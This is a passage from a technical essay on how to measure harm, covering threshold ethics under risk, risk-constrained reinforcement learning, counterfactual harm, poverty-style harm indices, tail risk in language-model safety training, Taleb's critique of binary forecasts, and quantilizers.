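Tarsney assesses each choice separately. The marksman faces two choices, each with an acceptable risk, and does not have to assess the combined risk as well. This holds even if the marksman can hit both skiers with a single bullet, since whether each one dies is still a separate decision. But if the only available shot hits both or neither, the marksman has a single choice with a 15% risk, and must let 20 people die. Shooting both is therefore permissible only if the marksman could have shot just one, which Tarsney admits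 is very counterintuitive.

Tarsney accepts this because the alternatives seem worse. Most people would permit a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, it's hard to forbid one agent from taking a thousand such risks over a lifetime, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 99.996%. It's almost as hard to object if the agent takes them all at the same moment, or by pressing a single button. A few more small steps lead to killing ten innocent people with certainty to save 10,000, which an absolutist can't permit. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

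Tarsney also offers a reason for having a threshold. In Tarsney's example, somebody would enjoy watching a match but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. Keeping a promise is assumed to be better than any enjoyment, and breaking one worse than any boredom. If the promise is at least 50% likely to exist, painting stochastically dominates watching the match, which means that it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. Its exceedance curve for value is therefore never below the match's. If the promise is less than 50% likely, the curves cross, and dominance no longer settles the matter. A threshold of 50% is therefore not arbitrary, but it is very lenient. It would let a judge punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent, so Tarsney treats it as a minimum that other principles may tighten.

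In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a rule for AI systems that accounts for severity. The system calculates the expected violation of duty for each option and rounds it, for example to the nearest whole death. It picks the option with the smallest rounded violation and uses expected value to break ties. Huemer's soldier would then shoot the brother, because 0.1 expected deaths rounds to zero, while 50 and 1,000,000 stay the same.

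Like C, this rule does not distinguish killing one person for certain from taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people, since both count as one expected death. It also permits an agent to divide a certain killing into 100 acts with a 1% risk each, because each risk rounds to zero. Barrington suggests finer rounding for agents that have already taken risks, but then what an agent may do depends on its history, as it did for Huemer's jurors.

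### Safety limits in reinforcement learning

Engineers have to choose between these measures when they train software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards. In the safe version, each run also adds up a cost for unwanted events, such as a robot entering a hazardous area. If L now stands for the total cost of a run, the three limits that Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, define are

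- expected cost: E[L] ≤ d
- probability of violation: P(L > d) ≤ ε
- worst-case average: CVaR_ε(L) ≤ d.

A program that meets the limit on the worst-case average also meets the other two. If more than a share ε of runs cost more than d, the average cost of the worst share ε of runs would also exceed d. But a program can meet the other two limits without meeting this one. With d at $1 million and ε at 1%, the bank's gamble meets the limits on expected cost and probability but exceeds the limit on the worst-case average a hundredfold.

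Most methods limit the expected cost, largely because it is easier to compute than the probability of violation. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that expected costs add up step by step, whereas the probability of violation depends on the whole run. They handle this by tracking how much of the cost budget remains, so that the program can take past costs into account and choose safer actions once it has used most of the budget.

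Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured what a limit on expected cost leaves uncontrolled. They took five standard algorithms that aim to keep the average cost per run within 25, and tested each trained program in 100 new runs. These are the results for a simulated robot that has to reach goals among hazards, averaged over three or four training runs per algorithm:

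| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO was the only algorithm to keep its average cost within the limit, but its worst runs had higher costs than the worst runs of three algorithms that exceeded the limit. The worst tenth of CPO's runs accounts for almost three-quarters of its total cost, and the other runs had an average cost below 6. CPO was therefore not reliably safe, and it earned so little reward that it wasn't useful either.

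Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on this task, some acting directly on the worst 10% of runs. None brought the worst-case average down to 25 or below. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while the worst-case average stayed above about 130. On tasks where simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit, several methods succeeded without losing much reward, including ordinary limits on the average set below 25 during training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks explain the difference, since the running robots could often complete a run that was both safe and successful, while the navigating robots rarely could.

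None of their four constraints limits the probability of violation. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports both how often programs exceed a budget of 25 and by how much. The versions that ignored risk exceeded the budget in more than 30% of runs on all but one type of navigation task. The UCP-NR version had the fewest violations but often had a larger expected excess cost than the UCP version, so ranking programs by the frequency of violations can again give a different order from ranking them by size.

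*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) compares a limit on probability with a limit on CVaR for choosing sequences of interventions, such as treatments for sepsis. When both rules produced overruns 15% of the time, both fell short of the best achievable outcome by 12.9 points in the sepsis setting and 12.8 in a partly simulated one. The CVaR rule did better in a third setting, which involved maintenance. The comparison matches the rules on how often they overrun but leaves out the size of the overruns, and accounting for size is the main reason to use CVaR.

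A limit on probability can also create a perverse incentive. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that break a safety constraint in some runs because those runs have lower operating costs. In one simulated environment, unsafe runs had an average operating cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for safe ones. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42% of runs were unsafe. Optimising only the cost of safe runs removed this incentive. The average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, although about 39% of runs were still unsafe.

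Developers of language models face a similar choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average, so a model can meet a target and still occasionally produce something severely harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces a single limit with stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model should exceed each level of cost no more often than a reference model does. Developers then don't need to choose a threshold or a share of worst cases, but the protection this gives depends on how safe the reference model is.

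Strict limits are hard to verify because they depend on rare events. If the bank took its gamble 100 times, it would have a 90% chance of never seeing the billion-dollar loss, in which case it would estimate all three measures as zero. If the loss occurred once, the estimated expected cost would be $10 million, ten times too high. Tangri and Calliess find that direct estimates of the probability of violation and of CVaR become unstable when the permitted share of violations is small. They instead use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of a large cost using only the mean and the variance. For the gamble, it guarantees that at most 1% of outcomes cost more than about $315 million. The true share is 0.1%, so the guarantee is cautious. However, the bank would need to know the variance to use it, and after 100 trials without a loss it would estimate the variance as zero too.

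## Harm spread over people: how many are hurt and how badly

Harm is distributed over people as well as over possible futures. Suppose one strategy causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people, and another causes 1,000 units to a single person. Both get the same yes-or-no label and the same total. Distinguishing them requires replacing each strategy's single ethical cost with a list of harms, h₁ to hₙ, one for each of the n people it could affect.

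| | 1,000 people lose 1 unit each | One person loses 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | Yes | Yes |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Worst individual harm | 1 | 1,000 |

The insurer's first-name rule is closer to the right-hand column. If it overcharges 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 customers by £900 each a year, it brings in £900,000 a year. Adding £9 to every premium would bring in the same amount but harm a hundred times as many people, hardly any of whom would notice.

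### When one group bears the losses

A list of harms doesn't show who the 1,000 overcharged drivers are. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one policy the victims are effectively random, while under the other they all come from an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. Every figure in the table above and the whole exceedance curve would be the same for both, yet people feel quite differently about the two policies.

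Beckers and colleagues suggest adding up everyone's harm and adding a fixed penalty if the average harm in some group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. Suppose the overcharged drivers all belong to an ethnic minority that makes up 5,000 of the insurer's customers. The minority's average loss is then £180, compared with £9 for all customers, so with a margin of £50 the penalty would apply. If the insurer overcharged 1,000 customers at random, only about 50 of them would belong to the minority. The minority's average loss would then be about £9, and there would be no penalty.

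The penalty is the same whether a group's average loss is £51 or £5,000 above the population's, so this proposal brings back a yes-or-no threshold for groups. Somebody also has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues mention that the list could include all sets of up to five people. But then each overcharged driver is a group of one with an average loss of £900, so random overcharging incurs the penalty too. If every available policy harms some listed group, they all incur the penalty and only total harm distinguishes them.

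### Worse off than what?

Whether a driver has lost £900 depends on what the driver would otherwise have paid. Harm in this sense is counterfactual. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under some alternative, so the choice of alternative can change the answer considerably.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

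| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it. Half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients who receive it.

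Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. If the two treatments' effects are independent, Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of the patients who die under Treatment 1, so they count 16% of patients as harmed by Treatment 1. They also count everyone whom Treatment 2 kills as harmed, even those who would have died of the disease, because the treatment caused their deaths.

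Critics object that if no treatment is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition compares every choice with the best possible action, so it can't express the obvious question of how many patients who died would have lived without treatment. Both objections seem fair, and a figure for harm means little unless its baseline is stated.

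The earlier paper *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defined only whether an action harms somebody. An action harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than both an alternative and a default level, such as the person's normal health. *Quantifying Harm* also defines the size of the harm as the gap between the actual outcome and the lower of the default and the alternative. Suppose the customary tip for a meal is $20. A diner who has $30 and leaves $20 does the waiter no harm, although $30 would have been better for the waiter. A diner who has only $5 and leaves $1 does $4 of harm.

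### The harm rate and the harm value

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure separately how many people lose and how much. The harm rate is the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action. The harm value is the average loss across everyone, counting those who don't lose as zero. On an exceedance curve over people, the harm rate is the height at the left-hand end and the harm value is the area under the curve.

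In one paper's introductory example, four patients receive either surgery or medication in each of two rounds. Surgery in both rounds gives the highest total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Switching to medication in the second round lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate. These rates imply that surgery harms two of the four patients in each round. Its one-point advantage in the second round is therefore the other patients' total gains minus those two patients' total losses. Under medication, the other patients miss out on their gains, but this doesn't count as harm because medication is the reference action.

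Li, Wu and Shi also trained treatment policies on synthetic records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months. The policy trained only for the best average outcome scored 6.06, compared with 3.35 for the treatments in the records, but its estimated harm rate was 26.8%. Adding a penalty for the harm rate cut that rate to 6.5–12.2%, depending on the size of the penalty, and lowered the score by 12–16%. These figures assume that a patient's outcomes under two treatments are uncorrelated, given the patient's condition. The penalty depends on how often harm occurs, so a slightly worse month counts the same as a complete treatment failure.

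The estimates are uncertain because the correlation between one patient's outcomes under two treatments cannot be determined from any data. Li, Wu and Shi tried correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their formula for the harm rate depends on the correlation, yet they report 26.8% for the first policy at all three values. This suggests that they evaluated that policy at only one value.

Groups with the same average benefit can have very different harm rates. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and kills none of them, but it saves 49% of the men and kills 21%.

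The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, so they would give men the treatment. Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit, but even then men would be treated unless killing one patient counted for more than about 2.3 times as much as saving one. Scauda and colleagues leave open whether men should be treated, but argue that women should come first if there isn't enough for everyone.

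### What an experiment can reveal about harm

An ordinary experiment can't show that a treatment killed 21% of men, because no patient both receives it and goes without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where 50% of users click when shown the old design and 50% click when shown the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users click and stopped the other half from clicking.

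Experiments can still set limits on the share of people harmed. If a share p₀ of people do well without a change and a share p₁ do well with it, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The upper limit holds because anyone harmed does well without the change and badly with it.

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 50% to 60%. The share of patients it kills could be anything from zero to 40%. In the worst case, it saves 50% and kills 40%. Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range considerably:

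| Patients | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% |
| Older half | 10% | 50% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 10% to 20% |

The treatment now certainly kills at least a tenth of all patients, although it raises survival on average. The obvious remedy is to treat only the older half.

Kallus proves that limits calculated in this way are the tightest that the data allow, and applies them to a French experiment that measured whether unemployed people found work within six months. For a switch from the standard programme to either public or private job counselling, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero when personal characteristics were ignored, but including them raised it above zero. Some people must therefore have been worse off with counselling, though the data don't show which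 ones.

Scauda and colleagues use the upper limit to decide who should be treated first. They maximise the average benefit while keeping the worst-case harm below a cap, which often means ranking groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm. In one of their examples, the best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more on average (50 percentage points against 40), but up to 15% of its members could be harmed, compared with 5% in the second. The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the second group has priority.

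### How economists measure poverty

Economists faced a similar choice between counting people and measuring how badly off they are. The simplest measure of poverty, the headcount, is the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. It is a binary measure, since someone £1 below the line counts the same as someone with no income at all. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, look back on the more general index that they published in 1984, which grew out of work on food poverty in Kenya:

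P_α = (1/n) × the sum of [(z − yᵢ) / z]^α over everyone who is poor.

Here z is the poverty line, yᵢ is a poor person's income and n is the size of the whole population. The term in square brackets is the person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line. If α (alpha) is 0, every poor person counts as 1, and the index is the headcount. If α is 1, it is the average shortfall, known as the poverty gap. If α is 2, a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. As α grows without limit, the index comes to depend only on the poorest people.

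In one example, five people have weekly incomes of £20, £60, £90, £150 and £200, and the poverty line is £100. A charity has £10 to give away.

| | Headcount (α = 0) | Poverty gap (α = 1) | Squared gap (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.162 |
| £10 to the person with £90 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.160 |
| £10 to the person with £20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.132 |

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, prove that a charity with a fixed budget reduces the headcount most by lifting the richest of the poor over the line, and that the same policy is best for any α below 1. With any α above 1, all the money should go to the poorest. The poverty gap falls by the same amount whichever poor people receive the money, provided that nobody receives more than they need to reach the line.

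A government that aims only to reduce the headcount may even have no reason to spend its whole budget. In an example from a World Bank textbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the poverty line is $1,100 and a government has $1,000 to spend on four poor people. It spends $100 and $300 lifting the two richest of them to the line. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the others, so spending it wouldn't reduce the headcount.

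A poverty measure can also combine the binary and graded models by adding a fixed loss for being poor to a loss that grows with the shortfall. *Discontinuous losses from poverty* (1997) shows that the best policy may then be to help the richest of the poor, the poorest, or both.

### The same index for harm

For harm, the loss hᵢ takes the place of the shortfall:

H_α = (1/n) × the sum of (hᵢ / m)^α over everyone who is harmed,

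where m is a unit of loss, such as £1. H₀ is the harm rate, and H₁ is the harm value in units of m. For the two strategies at the start, in a population of 100,000 and with m equal to one unit, the index gives:

| | 1,000 people lose 1 unit each | One person loses 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| α = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| α = 2 | 0.01 | 10 |

The result of Bourguignon and Fields also applies to compensation. An insurer that wants to lower its harm rate with a fixed budget for refunds will repay the smallest overcharges in full and leave the largest unrefunded. If it has to raise a fixed sum by overcharging, it keeps the harm rate lowest by taking the money from as few customers as possible. If it were minimising a harm measure with α above 1, it would spread the overcharge over everyone.

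The index for a whole population is the average of the indices for its groups, weighted by their size. Foster and colleagues value this property because it lets analysts compare regions consistently. For the insurer, a harm rate of 20% among the 5,000 minority customers and zero among the other 95,000 gives an overall rate of 1%. The overall rate would also be 1%, whatever the value of α, if the insurer overcharged 1,000 customers at random, so the insurer needs to publish the group figures as well.

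### Headaches and deaths

Choosing α means taking a position on whether small harms to many people can outweigh a grave harm to one. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose argument Beckers and colleagues discuss, compares one premature death with five million moderate headaches. Most people think the death is worse and would still think so if there were far more headaches. The best reason for this view is that each of the five million people suffers only one headache, and none of them could reasonably ask another person to die to prevent it.

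Norcross defends adding up harms by appealing to risks people already accept. Suppose five million people each drive to a pharmacy for headache medicine, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. About five of them will die. Most people don't object to such trips, so they seem to accept five deaths in exchange for relieving five million headaches. If five deaths are worse than one, it's hard to see how one death could be worse than all those headaches. A defender of the single victim can reply that the drivers each take the risk for their own benefit, whereas somebody who dies to spare others a headache gets nothing in return.

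Beckers and colleagues respond that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero but exaggerate an equal risk from something frightening, such as poisonous gas. This bias may well explain the judgements, but it doesn't justify them, since about five people die in either case. Beckers and colleagues do suggest that people might reasonably accept higher risks from activities that are part of normal life.

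Weighting probabilities in this way can also make a shared risk seem either worse or better than a certain harm. Certain harm to one person and a 0.1% risk of the same harm to each of 1,000 people both have one expected victim. If people treat 0.1% as 1%, the shared risk counts as ten victims, and if they treat it as zero, it counts as none.

No finite α captures the view that a death outweighs any number of headaches. If a death is a million times as bad as a headache, it is outweighed by just over a million headaches when α is 1, and by just over a trillion when α is 2. A trillion is far more than the number of people alive, so an α of 2 may be close enough in practice. Letting α grow without limit would capture the view, but then one person's loss of £1,001 would be worse than a million people losing £1,000 each.

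Another way to protect the single victim is to count harms but not benefits. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five dying patients. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. But in the example with two treatments, they took being cured as the default. Here, that would mean that letting the five patients die harms all five, and minimising total harm would favour killing Billy unless singling him out carried a large enough penalty.

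### Safe on average, unsafe for some prompts

The harm value ignores people's gains, just as the poverty gap ignores how rich the rich are. A plain average includes gains, so good results for some people can cancel out harm to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". The paper examines Safe RLHF, a method of training language models in which a second model assigns each answer a cost. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and training has to keep the average cost at or below zero. If the answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, even though one of the two users receives an unsafe answer.

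Their alternative, rectified policy optimization, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging, so very safe answers no longer earn any credit. The penalty is then a harm value, with a cost of zero as the baseline. They tested both methods on two small models:

| Model | Training method | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% |
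| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After training with Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B's average cost was well within the limit, but almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. The rectified method did better on both measures. However, when GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, it rated only 45.9% of the model's answers as safe after Safe RLHF and 68.6% after the rectified method.

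Comparing whole distributions of costs can still miss increases in severe harm. The training constraint in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* adds up the improvements over a reference model at each point of the distribution, but subtracts nothing where costs have risen. A model could therefore satisfy it by making mild answers milder, even if its worst answers became more harmful.

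## When a fraction limits severity and when it does not

The percentage of an optimiser's choices that are harmful indicates how much harm it does only when combined with a premise about the size of the costs. Without that premise, a figure of 1% does not show that the harm is small, and a figure of 99% does not show that it is grave. Below, p is the share of choices that are harmful, meaning their cost C is above zero. C can stand for the owner's expected penalty or for harm to other people, because the arithmetic is the same.

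### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose that every harmful choice costs at least c_min and at most c_max. Then

p × c_min ≤ average cost of all choices ≤ p × c_max.

This follows because the average cost of all choices is p times the average cost of a harmful choice, which lies between c_min and c_max.

A low fraction of harmful choices guarantees that the average harm is small only if there is a ceiling on the harm each choice can do. If 1% of an insurer's choices are harmful and none can cost more than £50 per policy, the average cost is at most 50 pence per policy. Without a ceiling there is no such limit, which is how the earlier optimiser Q could choose unethically only 1% of the time and still do twenty times as much harm as P.

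A ceiling on severity has to be set separately from the percentage. A bank can stop an AI agent from spending more than £200 per task, but this does not limit the damage if the agent publishes customers' medical records. The ceiling also has to cover any strategy a larger search might find, since the ethical cost of the chosen strategy can grow with the number of strategies searched.

Many studies count a choice as harmful only above some threshold τ. Choices below the threshold can then cost up to τ each, and the limits become

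p × τ ≤ average cost ≤ (1 − p) × τ + p × c_max.

With a threshold of £5, a ceiling of £50 and a p of 1%, the average cost is between 5 pence and £5.45. At the maximum, £4.95 of the average comes from choices that count as harmless under the study's definition. A higher threshold therefore raises the minimum average, but it also raises the maximum.

### One per cent of many decisions

A small average ethical cost per decision can add up. An optimiser with an independent 1% chance of harm per decision is 99.996% likely to do harm at least once in 1,000 decisions, like the agent who takes a thousand 1% risks of killing an innocent person. To keep the chance of any harm over 1,000 decisions below 1%, the chance per decision would have to be no more than about one in 100,000.

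How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If the worst a decision can do is overcharge somebody by £50, then 1,000 decisions have an expected total cost of at most £500, which the insurer can set aside for refunds. If one bad decision can bankrupt the firm, the average cost per decision is the wrong measure, because the firm has to survive every decision.

When a single rule determines every decision, as with the insurer's 100,000 quotes, either all of them are harmful or none are. The expected number of harmful decisions is the same as if they were made independently, so harm is less likely to occur but far more extensive when it does.

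### When nearly every choice is harmful

The argument "Nearly all choices are harmful, so the harm is grave" relies on the left-hand side of the inequality and requires a minimum cost per harmful choice. If 99% of choices are harmful and each of those costs at least £10, the average cost of a choice is at least £9.90. If a harmful choice can cost as little as a tenth of a penny, the guaranteed average is almost nothing. Beale and colleagues' theorem that p_U tends to 100% for normal returns implies no minimum cost, because it holds however slight the advantage of unethical strategies is.

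Even with a floor on the damage per run, the fraction cannot establish average damage above that floor. If half of an agent's runs each do at least £1,000 of damage, the average is at least £500, but the fraction is no evidence of damage in the millions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the gravest harms, arguing that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction. People live in many different places and some may adapt, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

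### What an average reveals about a fraction

An average does limit a fraction, by Markov's inequality:

share of choices that cost t or more ≤ average cost / t.

If the average cost is £2, at most 1% of choices can cost £200 or more. This is because the exceedance curve never rises, so a rectangle that is t wide and as high as the curve at t fits underneath it. The rectangle's area is t times the share of choices that cost t or more, and it cannot exceed the area under the whole curve, which is the average cost.

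The inequality doesn't give an upper limit on the average when only the fraction is known. If 1% of choices cost £200 or more, the rectangle shows that the average is at least £2, but it could be £2 million because the curve may extend any distance to the right.

A ceiling does exist if one also knows the second moment, E[C²], which is the average of the squared cost over all choices:

average cost ≤ √(p × E[C²]).

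To prove this, let m be the average cost of a harmful choice. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so m² ≤ E[C²]/p. Taking the square root and multiplying by p gives the result.

If E[C²] is 4, a p of 1% limits the average cost to 0.2, and a p of 0.01% limits it to 0.02. Dividing p by 100 divides the limit by only 10, because the remaining harmful choices could be much worse. The second moment is also harder to estimate than the average, because squaring gives rare, very large costs even more weight. The formula is most useful when something other than past data, such as a cap on compensation, limits the costs.

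### Three optimisers that are harmful 1% of the time

The next table compares three optimisers with a p of 1%. Costs are in any unit one likes.

| Cost of a harmful choice | Average harmful choice | Average of all choices | Choices that cost more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.01 | None |
| Anything up to 100 | At most 100 | At most 1 | None |
| Pareto, minimum 1, index 1.15 | 7.7 | 0.077 | 1 in 20,000 |

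The Pareto optimiser may do less harm on average than the one with a ceiling, whose average could be as high as 1. The ceiling is still valuable because that upper limit holds for any distribution of costs below 100. The Pareto optimiser's average is 0.077 only if its index is 1.15. It would be 0.21 at an index of 1.05, and infinite at 1 or below. The second moment doesn't help, because it is infinite for any index of 2 or less.

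An owner would find it hard to estimate the index from experience. Among 10,000 choices, about 100 would be harmful, and an index estimated from 100 costs has a standard error of about 0.115. An index low enough to make the average infinite would therefore be well within the margin of error. In addition, half of the Pareto average comes from the one harmful choice in 200 that costs more than 100, and a sample of 10,000 choices has a 60% chance of containing no such choice.

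### Yes-or-no forecasts of open-ended losses

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) argues that researchers who study judgement and risk routinely confuse fractions with severity. A binary forecast concerns whether an event happens, such as a loss above a threshold K. The payoff is the amount someone gains or loses, which usually depends on how far the loss exceeds K.

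Taleb's example is a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so the trader is right to forecast a rise and still bet on a fall.

The expected loss from cases above K equals their probability times their average size. People who multiply the probability by K instead assume that the average case above K is about as large as K. The table shows the size of this error as the average case above K divided by K. The log-normal distribution in the table has a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale.

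| Share of cases above K | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto, index 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.37 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.15 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

For thin tails, the ratio tends to 1 as K rises, so the shortcut causes little error far out in the tail. For a power law with index α, the ratio stays at α/(α − 1) however large K is. Among cases above K, the share that exceed x is (K/x)^α. The area under that curve to the right of K is K/(α − 1), and adding K gives a mean loss of K × α/(α − 1). In the log-normal column, the ratio also approaches 1, but so slowly that the shortcut still misses almost half of the expected loss at one case in 10,000.

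Taleb concludes that under a power law there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" to forecast with a yes or no. He says the investment bank Morgan Stanley tried in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in property prices, but its position gained from a mild fall and lost heavily from a steep one.

A probability and the associated loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this for a log-normal distribution that becomes more spread out while its average stays the same. Suppose the average cost stays at £1 and a regulator counts every case above £1 as a violation. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, violations make up 31% of cases and contribute 69 pence to the average. If it is 3, they make up only 7% of cases but contribute 93 pence. The regulator would see the violation rate fall by more than three-quarters even though violations contributed more to the average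 cost.

### The forecasters' reply

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer a later paper on this theme by Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, who attacked the research on "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Taleb and his co-authors called the methods a masquerade when applied to extreme events.

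Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were meant to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon have a clear outcome, not to estimate the tails of distributions. The organisers picked events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, and they grant that estimating the risk of a war with millions of deaths requires forecasts of whole distributions. They also grant that the benefit of superforecasting methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer.

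They counter that nobody can prepare for every catastrophe, so somebody has to judge which ones are likely enough to justify spending money on them. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasters also raise fewer false alarms. In their illustration, an alarm that catches 84% of real threats goes off in 50% of harmless cases if superforecasters run it, and in 67% if ordinary forecasters do.

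Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, respond that skill at predicting the probability of exceeding K "provides no information" on the expected loss above K. This goes too far. Their own formula is

expected loss from cases above K = K × P(C > K) + area under the exceedance curve beyond K.

The area can't be negative, so the probability sets a minimum for the expected loss. If the chance of a pandemic with at least a million deaths rises from 1% to 10%, the minimum expected number of deaths rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and a government has good reason to act on that. But the formula also supports their main point, because the probability sets no maximum, and with a fat tail the second term can be much larger than the first.

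### Using several thresholds

One compromise, based on the formula, is to forecast or count at several thresholds. Each threshold fixes one point on the exceedance curve. Because the curve never rises, two neighbouring points set upper and lower bounds on the area under the curve between them. The table applies this method to the earlier Pareto optimiser, per 1,000 choices.

| Range of cost | Share of choices above the start of the range | Area, at least | Area, at most | True area |
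|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 in 100 | 6 | 90 | 19 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 in 1,400 | 5 | 64 | 14 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 | 45 | 10 |
| Beyond 1,000 | 1 in 280,000 | 0 | No limit | 24 |

Someone who knew only that 1% of choices were harmful could conclude that 1,000 choices have an ethical cost of at least 10. The extra thresholds raise this minimum to 24 and cap the part of the curve up to 1,000 at 209. More thresholds would narrow that range further.

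The thresholds wouldn't help with the last row, which holds almost a third of the true total of 77. Taleb notes that copying an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. Each tenfold rise in cost divides the share by about 14, so one could extrapolate, but the pattern may not continue. If something caps the cost at 1,000, the last row drops out and the thresholds are enough.

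### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Some ways of choosing a strategy limit severity by design. One is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a deliberately weakened optimiser, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts from a distribution over strategies that its designers trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the strategies by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

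The guarantee depends on a limit described by Carey (2019) in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A quantilizer discards everything outside the top share q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it never picks a strategy more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. The same limit therefore applies to any group of strategies and to the average of any non-negative cost. The fraction of harmful choices, the average cost and every point on the exceedance curve are at most 1/q times their values under the trusted distribution.

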